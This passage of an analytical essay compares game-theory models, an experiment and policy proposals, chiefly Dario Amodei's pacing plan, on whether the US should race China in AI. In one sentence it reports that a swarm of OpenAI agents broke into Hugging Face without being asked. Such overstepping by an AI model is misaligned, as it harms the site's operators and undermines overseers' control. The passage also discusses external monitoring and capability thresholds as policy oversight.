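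AI systems that rapidly improved their successors could open up a much larger gap. But developers would also be most likely to lose control at that point, and a country that had lost control of its AI would have no advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum claim to have shown that a decisive lead is less likely than advocates of racing assume, not that it is impossible.

They sum up the argument in four payoff tables, combined below. Only the order of the numbers is meant to matter.

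| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What advocates of racing assume | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation has further benefits | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows are prisoner's dilemmas. In the third, racing is no better than holding back if the other side holds back, but it is never worse, so a cautious government might race just in case. Only the last row is an assurance game, so their conclusion depends on cooperation bringing benefits of its own, such as shared safety research and less risk of war.

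They may not need that step. They lower the payoff for racing when both sides race, but not when only one does. In Grace's games, a lone builder can also cause a catastrophe. Counting that danger would lower the payoff for racing alone, and could turn the second row into an assurance game without any help from cooperation.

Doubts about the value of winning also weaken the case for joining a race that a rival has already started. In the earlier example with D = 10, joining is no longer worthwhile once the loss from the rival's victory falls from 10 to about 4. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. They think such certainty is unrealistic, partly because a country that races gives its rival a reason to do the same.

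Together, the two papers pose a problem for advocates of racing. If superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, the dangers described in *The Manhattan Trap* apply, and if it does not, coming second is less terrible and there is less need to hurry. Racing is easiest to defend between these cases, where a lead is valuable enough to compete for but not so valuable that rivals would go to war to prevent it. Anthropic's picture of a continuing contest is close to this. It supports trying to stay ahead, but gives less reason to accept a large risk of catastrophe to do so.

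### If the rival's values are bad enough

Some of Grace's friends think racing can make sense even if it will probably kill everyone. They argue that if people do survive, whoever controls AI may decide the whole future, and a rival might use that power terribly.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 90 per cent if the rival builds alone and 95 per cent if both build. Joining the race adds only five percentage points of risk, but it halves the chance of survival. If the cost of building is negligible, joining is worthwhile only if the rival's victory would be more than half as bad as extinction. When survival is already unlikely, a small increase in risk eliminates a large share of the futures that the racer hopes to control. The friends' argument is much stronger if joining adds no risk.

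Grace doubts that foreign values would lead to a much worse future, since any group with vast intelligence at its disposal might have a similar chance of creating a good one. Her friends answer that the rival might be more foolish, and might make its current values permanent before thinking them through. Someone could reasonably consider a rival's victory more than half as bad as extinction if they expect it to bring an everlasting dictatorship, but not if they expect a worse but livable world.

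Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials might revive the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. Officials in several countries could reason this way at once. Each government might consider the risk it added acceptable, while the total risk became far higher than any of them would have chosen.

### What happens when a pause ends

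Another objection to holding back is that chips and algorithms may keep improving during a pause, so that when it ends, developers can suddenly build much more powerful systems than before. People often call this stored potential an overhang. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that such gains would accumulate during a pause, and that developers would eventually be able to surpass the paused frontier without large data centres.

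Grace mentions a related argument for moving quickly now. If developers build whatever they can as soon as they can, progress may be smoother, which would make it harder for any one developer to get far ahead and give everyone a more accurate idea of what AI can do. She thinks this is plausible but could easily be wrong, and she knows of no decisive analysis.

The objection is strongest against a pause that limits only the largest training runs, lets companies keep filling data centres with chips, and then ends all at once. Researchers would then have little time to study the intermediate systems, the same harm that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute to racing. The objection is weaker against limits that also cover chips, or against a slowdown that developers sustain for years. Researchers and governments could also use a pause to work on safety, so even one that ended badly might leave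 them better prepared.

### If leaders do not believe in the danger

A catastrophe can deter a government only if the government believes it might happen. In Grace's mixed game, suppose A thinks the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent but B thinks it is 5 per cent. B expects to gain 8 by building alone and to lose only 1.5 if both build, so B will build whatever A does. If A knows this, A does better by building too, because it expects a payoff of −6 instead of −10. One sceptic is therefore enough to start a race, even if the other player thinks the race is as likely as not to kill them both.

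Leaders' disbelief in the dangers of AI is a serious problem for anyone who expects self-interest to prevent a race. Trump has already said the dangers will not materialise, and Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers without direct experience of superintelligence to treat it as science fiction. They add that the same disbelief may make a war over AI less likely, since a government that does not take superintelligence seriously has no reason to bomb a data centre to prevent it.

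Grace is more optimistic about changing people's minds. She observes that people everywhere avoid eating sand without a treaty, because almost everyone knows it would be bad for them. If AI is so dangerous that building it would be a bad choice even for someone with no competitors, spreading good information might produce much of the restraint needed. If AI is less dangerous than that, each side would still need some assurance that the other would hold back.

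Knowing the risk may do less to restrain companies. Grace notes in TIME that whether Meta beats Microsoft might not matter much to most people, but can matter enormously to researchers and investors who want fame or money. They would receive much of the reward for winning, while the whole world would share the danger. An executive could therefore agree with everyone else about the risk and still find it worthwhile to race.

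## The case for slowing down within a lead or by agreement

Someone can believe that China will keep building AI, and even that its government would misuse a victory, without concluding that America must go as fast as possible. A country that is ahead can lose some time and still be ahead, and rivals who slow down together need not fall behind each other. In two essays from the autumn of 2026, Dario Amodei asks democracies to use their lead to slow down. Some of his critics think the lead is far too short for that and want a deal with China instead.

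### Slowing down by no more than the lead

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying them would have taught developers little about controlling dangerous AI. He changed his mind in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, without being asked to. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment.

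His September essay proposes three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators much the same access as its own employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
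- Democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Until there is an agreement with China, democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's warning that if they slowed down more, Chinese projects would pull ahead and could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. Bauschard objects that Amodei fears losing control of AI in general but treats it as an obedient tool when he discusses China. The objection isn't quite fair, because Amodei begins the quoted passage by saying that Chinese projects would run the same alignment risks.

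A little arithmetic makes the limit exact. Suppose America is L months ahead, both countries normally advance at the same speed, and China never changes its own. If America slows to a fraction s of that speed, its lead shrinks by 1 − s months every month and is gone after L/(1 − s) months. America has by then made progress that would have taken sL/(1 − s) months at full speed, so the time it has gained is:

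L/(1 − s) − sL/(1 − s) = L

With a six-month lead over China, America could stop AI development for six months or work at half speed for a year. Either way, it would gain six months of extra time and use up its lead. To keep a three-month lead, it could gain only three months. It would gain more if China slowed down whenever America did, which is plausible for Chinese developers who learn from American models.

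According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei writes that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If so, using the entire lead to slow down would usually give them at most an extra year, the low end of what he hopes for. Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) explains that he thinks tighter export controls on chips and better security could widen the lead over the next three to five years. That may be too slow, since he also thinks AI systems able to build their own successors could arrive soon.

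### A law with a waiting period

In Part 2, published on 30 November, Amodei outlines a law for frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describe its five principles:

- Companies assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release.
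- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test and audit the models, and regulators can block any that pose an unacceptable risk.
- Every frontier company accepts embedded evaluators.
- A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. An agency can extend the wait, and safety work is exempt.
- An agency sets capability thresholds, and a company may not train or deploy a model beyond one unless its safety measures have improved to match.

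The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little or no human involvement. If AI could build a better successor every two weeks, it could produce 26 generations in a year. A 90-day wait would cut that to about four and give people time to study each model before it helped to build another. The rule would slow companies down much less today, because their researchers can keep working with older models while they wait. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version.

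The rule also reduces the lead. If each wait delayed a company by the full 90 days and Chinese developers did not wait, two generations would use up a six-month lead. Because the rule applies only to large improvements, a company might avoid it by dividing one large improvement into several small ones, unless the agency noticed. Diario TI points out that the essay also gives no figures for the capability thresholds.

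### Who would enforce the limits

Amodei wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is for aircraft and medicines, because one company that ignored the rules could endanger everybody. He was less clear about this in his September essay, which compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026) replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Part 2 partly answers him, since regulators could stop a company from training a model.

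The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that regulators would learn enough to use this power well. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also thinks a company could easily write a misleading risk report if it wanted to. According to Freedom Bunker, the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam complains that Amodei says nothing about how to keep officials with so much power in line.

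Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal on the same day as Part 2. OpenAI wants evolving limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and wants developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. At the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that people can still monitor their models. Altman and Brockman don't name anyone who would set these limits or punish a company for breaking them. They call for "shared standards", and Altman added on X that "society will have to decide" how much smarter than people AI should become, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

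Without penalties, shared standards would last only if each company believed the others were keeping them, and OpenAI says it often cannot tell whether they are. It has therefore decided to publish its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are roughly as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely next words.

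A common measure would make it harder for a company to cheat by hiding its progress. It would also partly answer Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. But training can make a model better at using tools or breaking into computers without much improving its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts ordinary text. OpenAI itself would use perplexity only alongside other tests.

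### Why some critics want to pause first

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks governments have to reach an agreement. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the group recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that America is serious. America would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, for which the group suggests two models, Plan A and Plan S. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, America would turn to Plan B and resume development "as slowly as possible without losing to China", while looking for ways to slow China down.

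Plan B is close to what Amodei proposes now. The main disagreement is about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Lifland expects it to take many years, even with AI helping with the research, and no plausible lead would be that long. If he is right, Amodei's plan can reduce the danger but cannot make it very small without China's cooperation.

However, if America paused first for six months while it negotiated and China did not, a six-month lead would be gone before Plan B began. A Chinese government that wanted to catch up could drag out the talks. Pausing first makes more sense if China is already inclined to hold back and mainly needs evidence that America will too, as in an assurance game.

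### Protection for the companies already ahead

Some American critics suspect that Amodei's plan is meant to limit competition. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points to his request for a narrow exemption from antitrust law that would let companies discuss safety with one another. It argues that pacing would let companies that lose money on the race spend less without worrying that more aggressive competitors would overtake them. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) adds that large companies can absorb the cost of regulation more easily than new ones.

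Amodei would exempt smaller companies from the law, which partly answers this. But a newcomer would face the full cost as soon as it reached the frontier and became a serious competitor to Anthropic.

The accusation that leading companies would profit from slowing down together also makes restraint look more feasible, because if it is true, competition does not force them to race. The American Conservative compares embedded evaluators to published railway rates, which stopped members of a cartel from secretly undercutting one another. The comparison is a criticism, but a safety agreement needs the same protection against cheating. Whether such an agreement would benefit the public depends on how dangerous the race is, which the companies' motives do not determine.

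### How a wider lead might look from China

Amodei wants both to widen America's lead and to cooperate with China, but these aims may conflict. Like *The Manhattan Trap*, Bauschard warns that China might act before a huge American lead becomes permanent. He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics said Beijing might respond by moving against Taiwan and disrupting American AI development.

The Chinese state-run Global Times has already called the plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In a letter to the Straits Times (*Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*), Falcucci accepts that export controls may be sound but thinks it unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate. He would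 rather start from what both countries stand to lose.

This is a serious problem for a plan that needs a wider lead at first and an agreement later, because the measures that widen the lead could prevent an agreement. However, China agreed to talks on AI in September, while America was still restricting its access to advanced chips. So export controls do not rule out all cooperation, although agreeing to talk commits China to much less than agreeing to slow down.

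### What an agreement could cover

According to Kumari, Amodei thinks countries could agree to ban certain dangerous uses of AI, test models for acute risks, create a global standards body, or limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks a broad limit on AI progress would be much harder to achieve, because a country could gain so much by breaking it. Any agreement would need either strong verification or a scope narrow enough that a country could not gain an overwhelming military advantage by cheating.

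In June Anthropic had gone further and suggested a global mechanism to slow or even pause AI, loosely modelled on treaties on intermediate-range missiles. All the leading laboratories would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think this was "a genuine call to slow down", and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Anthropic has since delayed training its next model, which is some evidence against his view.

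Two public statements also favour mutual restraint. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from the end of July 2026, computer scientists asked for support in developing the tools needed to pace AI development. A government could give this support without yet deciding to slow down. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute proposed a ban on superintelligence. The ban would not restrict weaker AI, but countries would have to agree on what counts as superintelligence and detect attempts to build it.

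Official cooperation is much more modest. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. By early December the status of both was unclear, according to the Free Press Journal, which cites the South China Morning Post. Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting at November's APEC summit in Shenzhen. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said the two countries still need to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report.

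There may be room for a narrow agreement, even though Chinese experts have rejected a general slowdown. Gao Wen, who told the Hong Kong forum that development is paramount, also said that restrictions should target systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Amodei has a similar concern about recursive self-improvement. But Xue Lan, who heads an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University, warned the same forum that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set. An agreement that applied only after a model crossed those limits could therefore take effect too late.

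## What formal models and experiments say about when racing pays

Amodei wants a leader to slow down without giving up its lead, while Aschenbrenner expects a country that is barely ahead to keep racing. Who is closer to right depends partly on the game the rivals are playing. Grace's games can't resolve the disagreement, because the players choose only once and neither starts ahead. Other models let players trade some safety for speed, start with a lead, or respond to each other over time. In all of these models, racing is the best choice under some conditions, but those conditions differ from model to model.

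### Cutting safety to finish first

Much of this work builds on a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI causes no disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing one.

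*Racing to the Precipice* finds that adding teams or making them more hostile to one another can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Giving teams more information can also increase it, a result Armstrong and colleagues call surprising.

In a simple case, adding a third team to a two-team race makes disaster more likely. Suppose every team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each team thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. If two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each does best with a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With three teams, the best level falls to one third and the chance of disaster rises to 67 per cent, because a team benefits from its own precautions only if it wins, and it wins less often against more rivals.

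If all the teams can see one another's capabilities, the leader can set its safety level no higher than its lead. Otherwise, the second-place team could overtake it by dropping some of its own precautions. A team that leads by 0.1 therefore has to accept a 90 per cent chance of disaster. The average chance across all possible leads is 67 per cent with two teams and 75 per cent with three, both higher than when the teams know nothing about capabilities.

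Two assumptions make cutting safety attractive in this model. Teams choose only once, so nobody can respond when a rival rushes. A disaster is also never worse than losing to the most hated rival, so a team that expects to lose has little reason to be careful.

### When one state is ahead

Roussel and colleagues drop the assumption about disasters. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe costs C, which can be much larger than 1. The more capable state is more likely to win, but a state improves its chances by racing while the other pauses. A pausing state can still win, so a pause in this model is a slower and perfectly safe route to superintelligence.

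A state does best to pause if C is at least as large as:

- W(1 − e^(−B))q / (1 − s) − 1, if its rival pauses
- sW(e^B − 1)q / (1 − s) − 1, if its rival races

Here q is the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and s is the chance that a winner that raced avoids catastrophe. B measures how much racing improves a state's chances, and equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

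The table gives these thresholds for one of the cases that Roussel and colleagues plot. In this case, the winner takes everything (W = 1), uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1) and a winner that races has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

| Position of the state | Smallest C at which it pauses if its rival pauses | Smallest C at which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Level with its rival | 1.6 | 8.9 |
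| Ahead, with an 88% chance of winning | Any cost | 1.4 |
| Behind, with a 12% chance of winning | 3.6 | 16.4 |

If the states are level and C is below 1.6, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game, in which each does best by matching the other's choice to race or pause, and both are better off if both pause. Above 8.9, both pause regardless.

If one state is clearly ahead, both still race when C is below 1.4. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses while the laggard races, because the leader would probably win anyway and the laggard has little chance of winning safely. Above 3.6, the leader's pause is enough to make the laggard pause too.

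The most dangerous position is when states are nearly level, because a little extra speed is then most likely to decide who wins. Level states may still race when a catastrophe would be eight times as bad as a safe victory would be good, while a clear leader would stop at a much lower ratio. The range of ratios at which a race is certain is widest when one state is slightly ahead. If the leader has about a 79 per cent chance of winning, both states race until the ratio reaches 3.1.

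This gives Amodei's plan some support, but only where the lead is large. If the leader in the table pauses while the laggard races, the leader's chance of winning falls from 88 to 62 per cent, but the chance of catastrophe falls from 15 to about 6 per cent. The risk falls this much because the model assumes that only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. In reality, a laggard might lose control of its AI without ever taking the lead.

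The 15 per cent figure comes from surveys, not measurements of AI systems. Typical forecasts of human extinction are around 5 per cent, but in one large survey between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. An older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 per cent. Roussel and colleagues chose a number in between. They also assume that pausing removes the danger completely, which favours a moratorium.

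Changing the 15 per cent risk affects speed as well as danger, because a state in this model gains speed only by giving up safety. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk, level states would start to pause together at a cost of 2.9 instead of 1.6, but would pause alone at 5.2 instead of 8.9. Doubling the uncertainty, σ, to 0.2 lowers both thresholds, to 0.8 and 2.2, because skipping precautions is less likely to win the race when it is less clear what winning requires.

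The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. Its algebra still shows that self-interest can favour a moratorium. Whether it does today depends on C, and the authors think the room for a moratorium is currently limited.

### Two companies that can respond to each other

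In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies can see each other's progress and change speed at any time. Speed ranges from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of institutions, advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. While either company is above the threshold, a disaster can end both companies' profits at any moment. Otherwise there is no danger. The rate at which disasters arrive, called the hazard, can grow as the leading company moves further above the threshold.

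A company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's. The companies can race whatever happens or pace, meaning advance together at the speed of safety. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a number that summarises how dangerous it would be to race from the threshold.

| Effective hazard | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not lasting pacing |
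| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing regardless of the danger |

Each cutoff is the profit growth a company gives up by slowing from full speed to g. If it slows alone, it gives up (1 − g)α. If its rival slows too, the company gets back (1 − g)β of that, because the rival's progress reduces its profits less. Between the cutoffs, the danger is great enough to justify slowing together but not alone, so this is another assurance game.

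In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half of full speed, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, between the two. A company with a small lead would gain from pacing if its rival also paced after catching up. If the rival will race forever, the leader earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profits by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up. The leader therefore races, although doing so earns it only about 1.5 per cent more.

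Pacing isn't guaranteed even if both companies are willing. A leader that slows down lets its rival catch up, which is worthwhile only if safety is not too far behind. Otherwise the wait would be long and dangerous, and the leader does better to keep its lead by racing on. Faster progress in safety, greater danger and more patient companies each make pacing easier to sustain.

Pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress. Suppose safety advances at half the speed at which companies could develop AI, and they can hide their progress for six months. A company that cheats by going at full speed then gains a lead worth three months of full-speed progress before anyone notices, and it keeps that lead even if its rival starts racing at once. If racing is dangerous enough, a company won't cheat no matter how long it could hide its progress. At intermediate levels of danger,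 pacing lasts only if progress can't stay hidden for long.

Under Fudenberg and Koh's formula, with the growth rates above and a constant hazard, the delay can be about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. Inspectors therefore have to be quickest where the danger is only moderate. The embedded evaluators that Amodei wants could help by reporting on a model before its developer releases it.

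Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals makes a race more dangerous, whereas here it helps to prevent one. The results differ because teams in their model choose only once, so a team that learns its rival is close can only respond by cutting safety. Players who can keep adjusting their speed can also use the information to reward restraint and respond to cheating. Real companies can adjust their speed, which is a reason to favour openness, unless one of them is so close to a decisive victory that its rivals would have no time to respond.

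The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about their own profits. Companies that also cared about the harm a disaster would do to everyone else would have more reason to slow down.

### Why three laboratories might move too fast

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a race between three laboratories in months and percentages. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. Finishing early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out the future profits of all three.

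Gan compares the race with a common rule that gives every laboratory the same research share, chosen to maximise their combined profits. He also works out what happens if one laboratory adopts that share alone and the others respond in their own interest.

| | Share of compute spent on capability research | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
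| One holds back alone | 0.06% for that laboratory, 35% for the others | 69 months for that laboratory, about 20 for the others | 57% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The race is so much faster because each laboratory weighs another month's delay differently from the group. Under the common rule, waiting another month is worthwhile if it reduces the cumulative hazard, roughly the sum of the monthly risks, by 0.25 per cent. A racing laboratory would need a reduction of 8.3 per cent. Counting only its own third of the danger triples the threshold to 0.75 per cent, and its fear of losing the prize adds the other 7.5 percentage points.

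Restraint by one laboratory reduces the danger only about a quarter as much as the common rule does. Most of that reduction comes from the danger the laboratory itself no longer creates, and its rivals slow down only a little. Restraint by a single leader looks more effective in Roussel and colleagues' model because a developer that loses the race is harmless there, whereas in Gan's model every laboratory adds to the danger, even if it finishes late.

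Compulsory safety work also does little by itself. If all laboratories have to spend 25 per cent of their compute on safety instead of 5 per cent, they race harder, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 per cent. Adding a common rule on speed to the same safety spending would reduce it to 4 per cent. Gan concludes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on controls and audits that six companies signed in September, would not slow the race.

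Gan finds one alternative to a common rule. If all three laboratories published their capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. But foreign rivals could read the findings too, and Gan's model doesn't include those rivals.

These figures describe an invented scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He also assumed that racing laboratories spend half their compute on capability research, and then chose the strength of competition that would make them do so. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain an 18-month race, not that competition would produce one. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, a common rule reduces it to about 4 per cent. That is still a large improvement, but it removes 21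 percentage points of risk instead of 69.

The calibration fails for some plausible inputs. If the race at full speed takes less than about 13 months, no strength of competition makes laboratories settle on a 50 per cent share. In a race that short, laboratories facing the original strength of competition would put 95 per cent of their compute into research, the most the model allows.

The calibration also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent. The laboratories would then spend more than half their compute on research even without a prize for finishing first, because they want their profits sooner and bear only a third of the danger. According to Gan, surveys of AI researchers give typical estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, so this case is plausible. If the risk is that low, removing the prize would not be enough to slow the laboratories, but a common rule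 still could.

The case for delay also depends on safety research making steady progress. Gan assumes that a year of research cuts the remaining hazard to 36 per cent of its previous level. If research achieved nothing, delay would only keep the world exposed to dangerous systems for longer, and even the common rule would not require it.

### How people behave in an imitation race

These models assume that players calculate perfectly, but real people do not. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paid people to play a simulated race online. They analysed the choices of 338 participants, who played in pairs as rival technology companies.

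In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The winner received a prize worth £2, on top of smaller payments for each round. But a winner who had developed unsafely might suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The risk was higher the more often they had chosen the unsafe option, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

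Participants chose the unsafe option 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was either 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no difference. Participants' general willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, did not predict unsafe choices either.

The rules may explain why a 90 per cent risk deterred so few people. A player who chose the unsafe option once in nine rounds, against a rival who never did, would win the race with only a 10 per cent chance of a setback. That player would earn about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for playing safe throughout and sharing the prize. Many real shortcuts may be similarly tempting, because each adds little risk but could decide the race.

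The rival's last move mattered more. Among players who had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had played unsafely.

Players who were behind also tended to choose the unsafe option more often, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen the safe option, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to 57 per cent. This result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out each player's first choice. The pattern did not hold among players who had just chosen the unsafe option.

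Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns still need to be confirmed in a new experiment. They also caution that they have not shown that one player's move caused the other's. A setback in the experiment harmed only the player who suffered it, while a catastrophe from AI could also destroy the rival. The experiment is therefore modest evidence that people match a rival's risk-taking, and little evidence of how they would treat a shared danger.

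### The numbers the models need

None of the models supports the claim that racing is always the best choice whatever rivals do. In the models of Roussel and colleagues, Fudenberg and Koh, and Gan, enough danger gives even selfish players a reason to slow down, and under some conditions they would slow down together but not alone. Anyone who claims that competition makes restraint on AI infeasible therefore has to argue that the real danger is too low to give rivals a reason to slow down, or that they could not trust each other enough to do so.

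The models cannot establish the real chance of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues take their figure from surveys, Gan takes his from a scenario, and Fudenberg and Koh leave it as a variable with no assigned value. Narrowing the range between 5 and 75 per cent would take evidence about how AI systems behave and how quickly safety research reduces the danger, rather than better mathematics.

It is just as hard to know how high leaders think that chance is. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising. They cite the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the safety institutes that governments then set up. This is good evidence that the subject has become respectable, but weaker evidence of what the people who would have to order a pause believe, since Trump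 has dismissed the dangers.

In their model, both states also have the same estimate of how much harm a catastrophe would do. In reality, each government has to guess the other's estimate. When the rivals are level, a leader who thinks the harm would about equal the benefit of winning will race, while one who thinks it would be ten times the benefit will stop whatever the other does. Two leaders could reach these different estimates from the same evidence about AI.

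## Whether China would overtake a United States that slowed down

If the United States slowed down, China might not be able to keep its present pace, because it seems to have stayed close partly by learning from American models. Most estimates put Chinese models six to eight months behind American ones. Amodei assumes that China would keep its pace when he claims that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. The evidence suggests that a moderate slowdown would shrink America's lead without ending it, unless AI starts to speed up its own development during the slowdown.

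### How far behind China is

Researchers usually measure China's lag by how long ago an American model first performed as well as the best Chinese model does now. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines scores from many tests into one index, finds an average gap of about seven months, according to ChinaTalk. The MIT researcher Shayne Longpre, citing Epoch, told Fast Company Middle East that the gap was three to six months, but he was comparing open-weight models with closed ones. Developers in any country can release open-weight models, so that gap can shrink without China catching up at all.

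On cyber tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws, leading Chinese open-weight models now match closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to figures from the UK government's AI Security Institute reported by NDTV. A joint American and British assessment found that Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, was about six months behind in cyber abilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

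Tests with published questions probably understate how far Chinese models are behind American ones. Håvard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher, found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He suspects that Chinese laboratories train their models to do well on the public tests, perhaps without meaning to. DeepSeek presented its V4 Pro as roughly level with the latest American models, but an American government centre tested it privately and found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months older. The centre also claimed that the gap was widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that an independent index shows it holding steady.

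Some measures make the gap look much smaller. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that China had "nearly erased" the American lead, according to *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026). *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) reports that the difference between the best American and Chinese models on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, fell from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent. The Arena result is compatible with a gap of seven months, because if both models answer everyday questions well, voters may barely be able to tell them apart, even if one is far better at difficult work.

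Release dates may also understate the American lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often wait months to release their most capable models, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's analysis adds two months for this, which would make the real lead about nine months. The estimate also depends on its timing, because the gap looks largest just before a Chinese release and smallest just after.

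All of these figures are backward-looking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes them from the forward-looking gap, which is how long China will take to reach today's American frontier. The forward-looking gap is the one that matters for a slowdown, and it depends on how China has kept up so far.

### How Chinese developers follow

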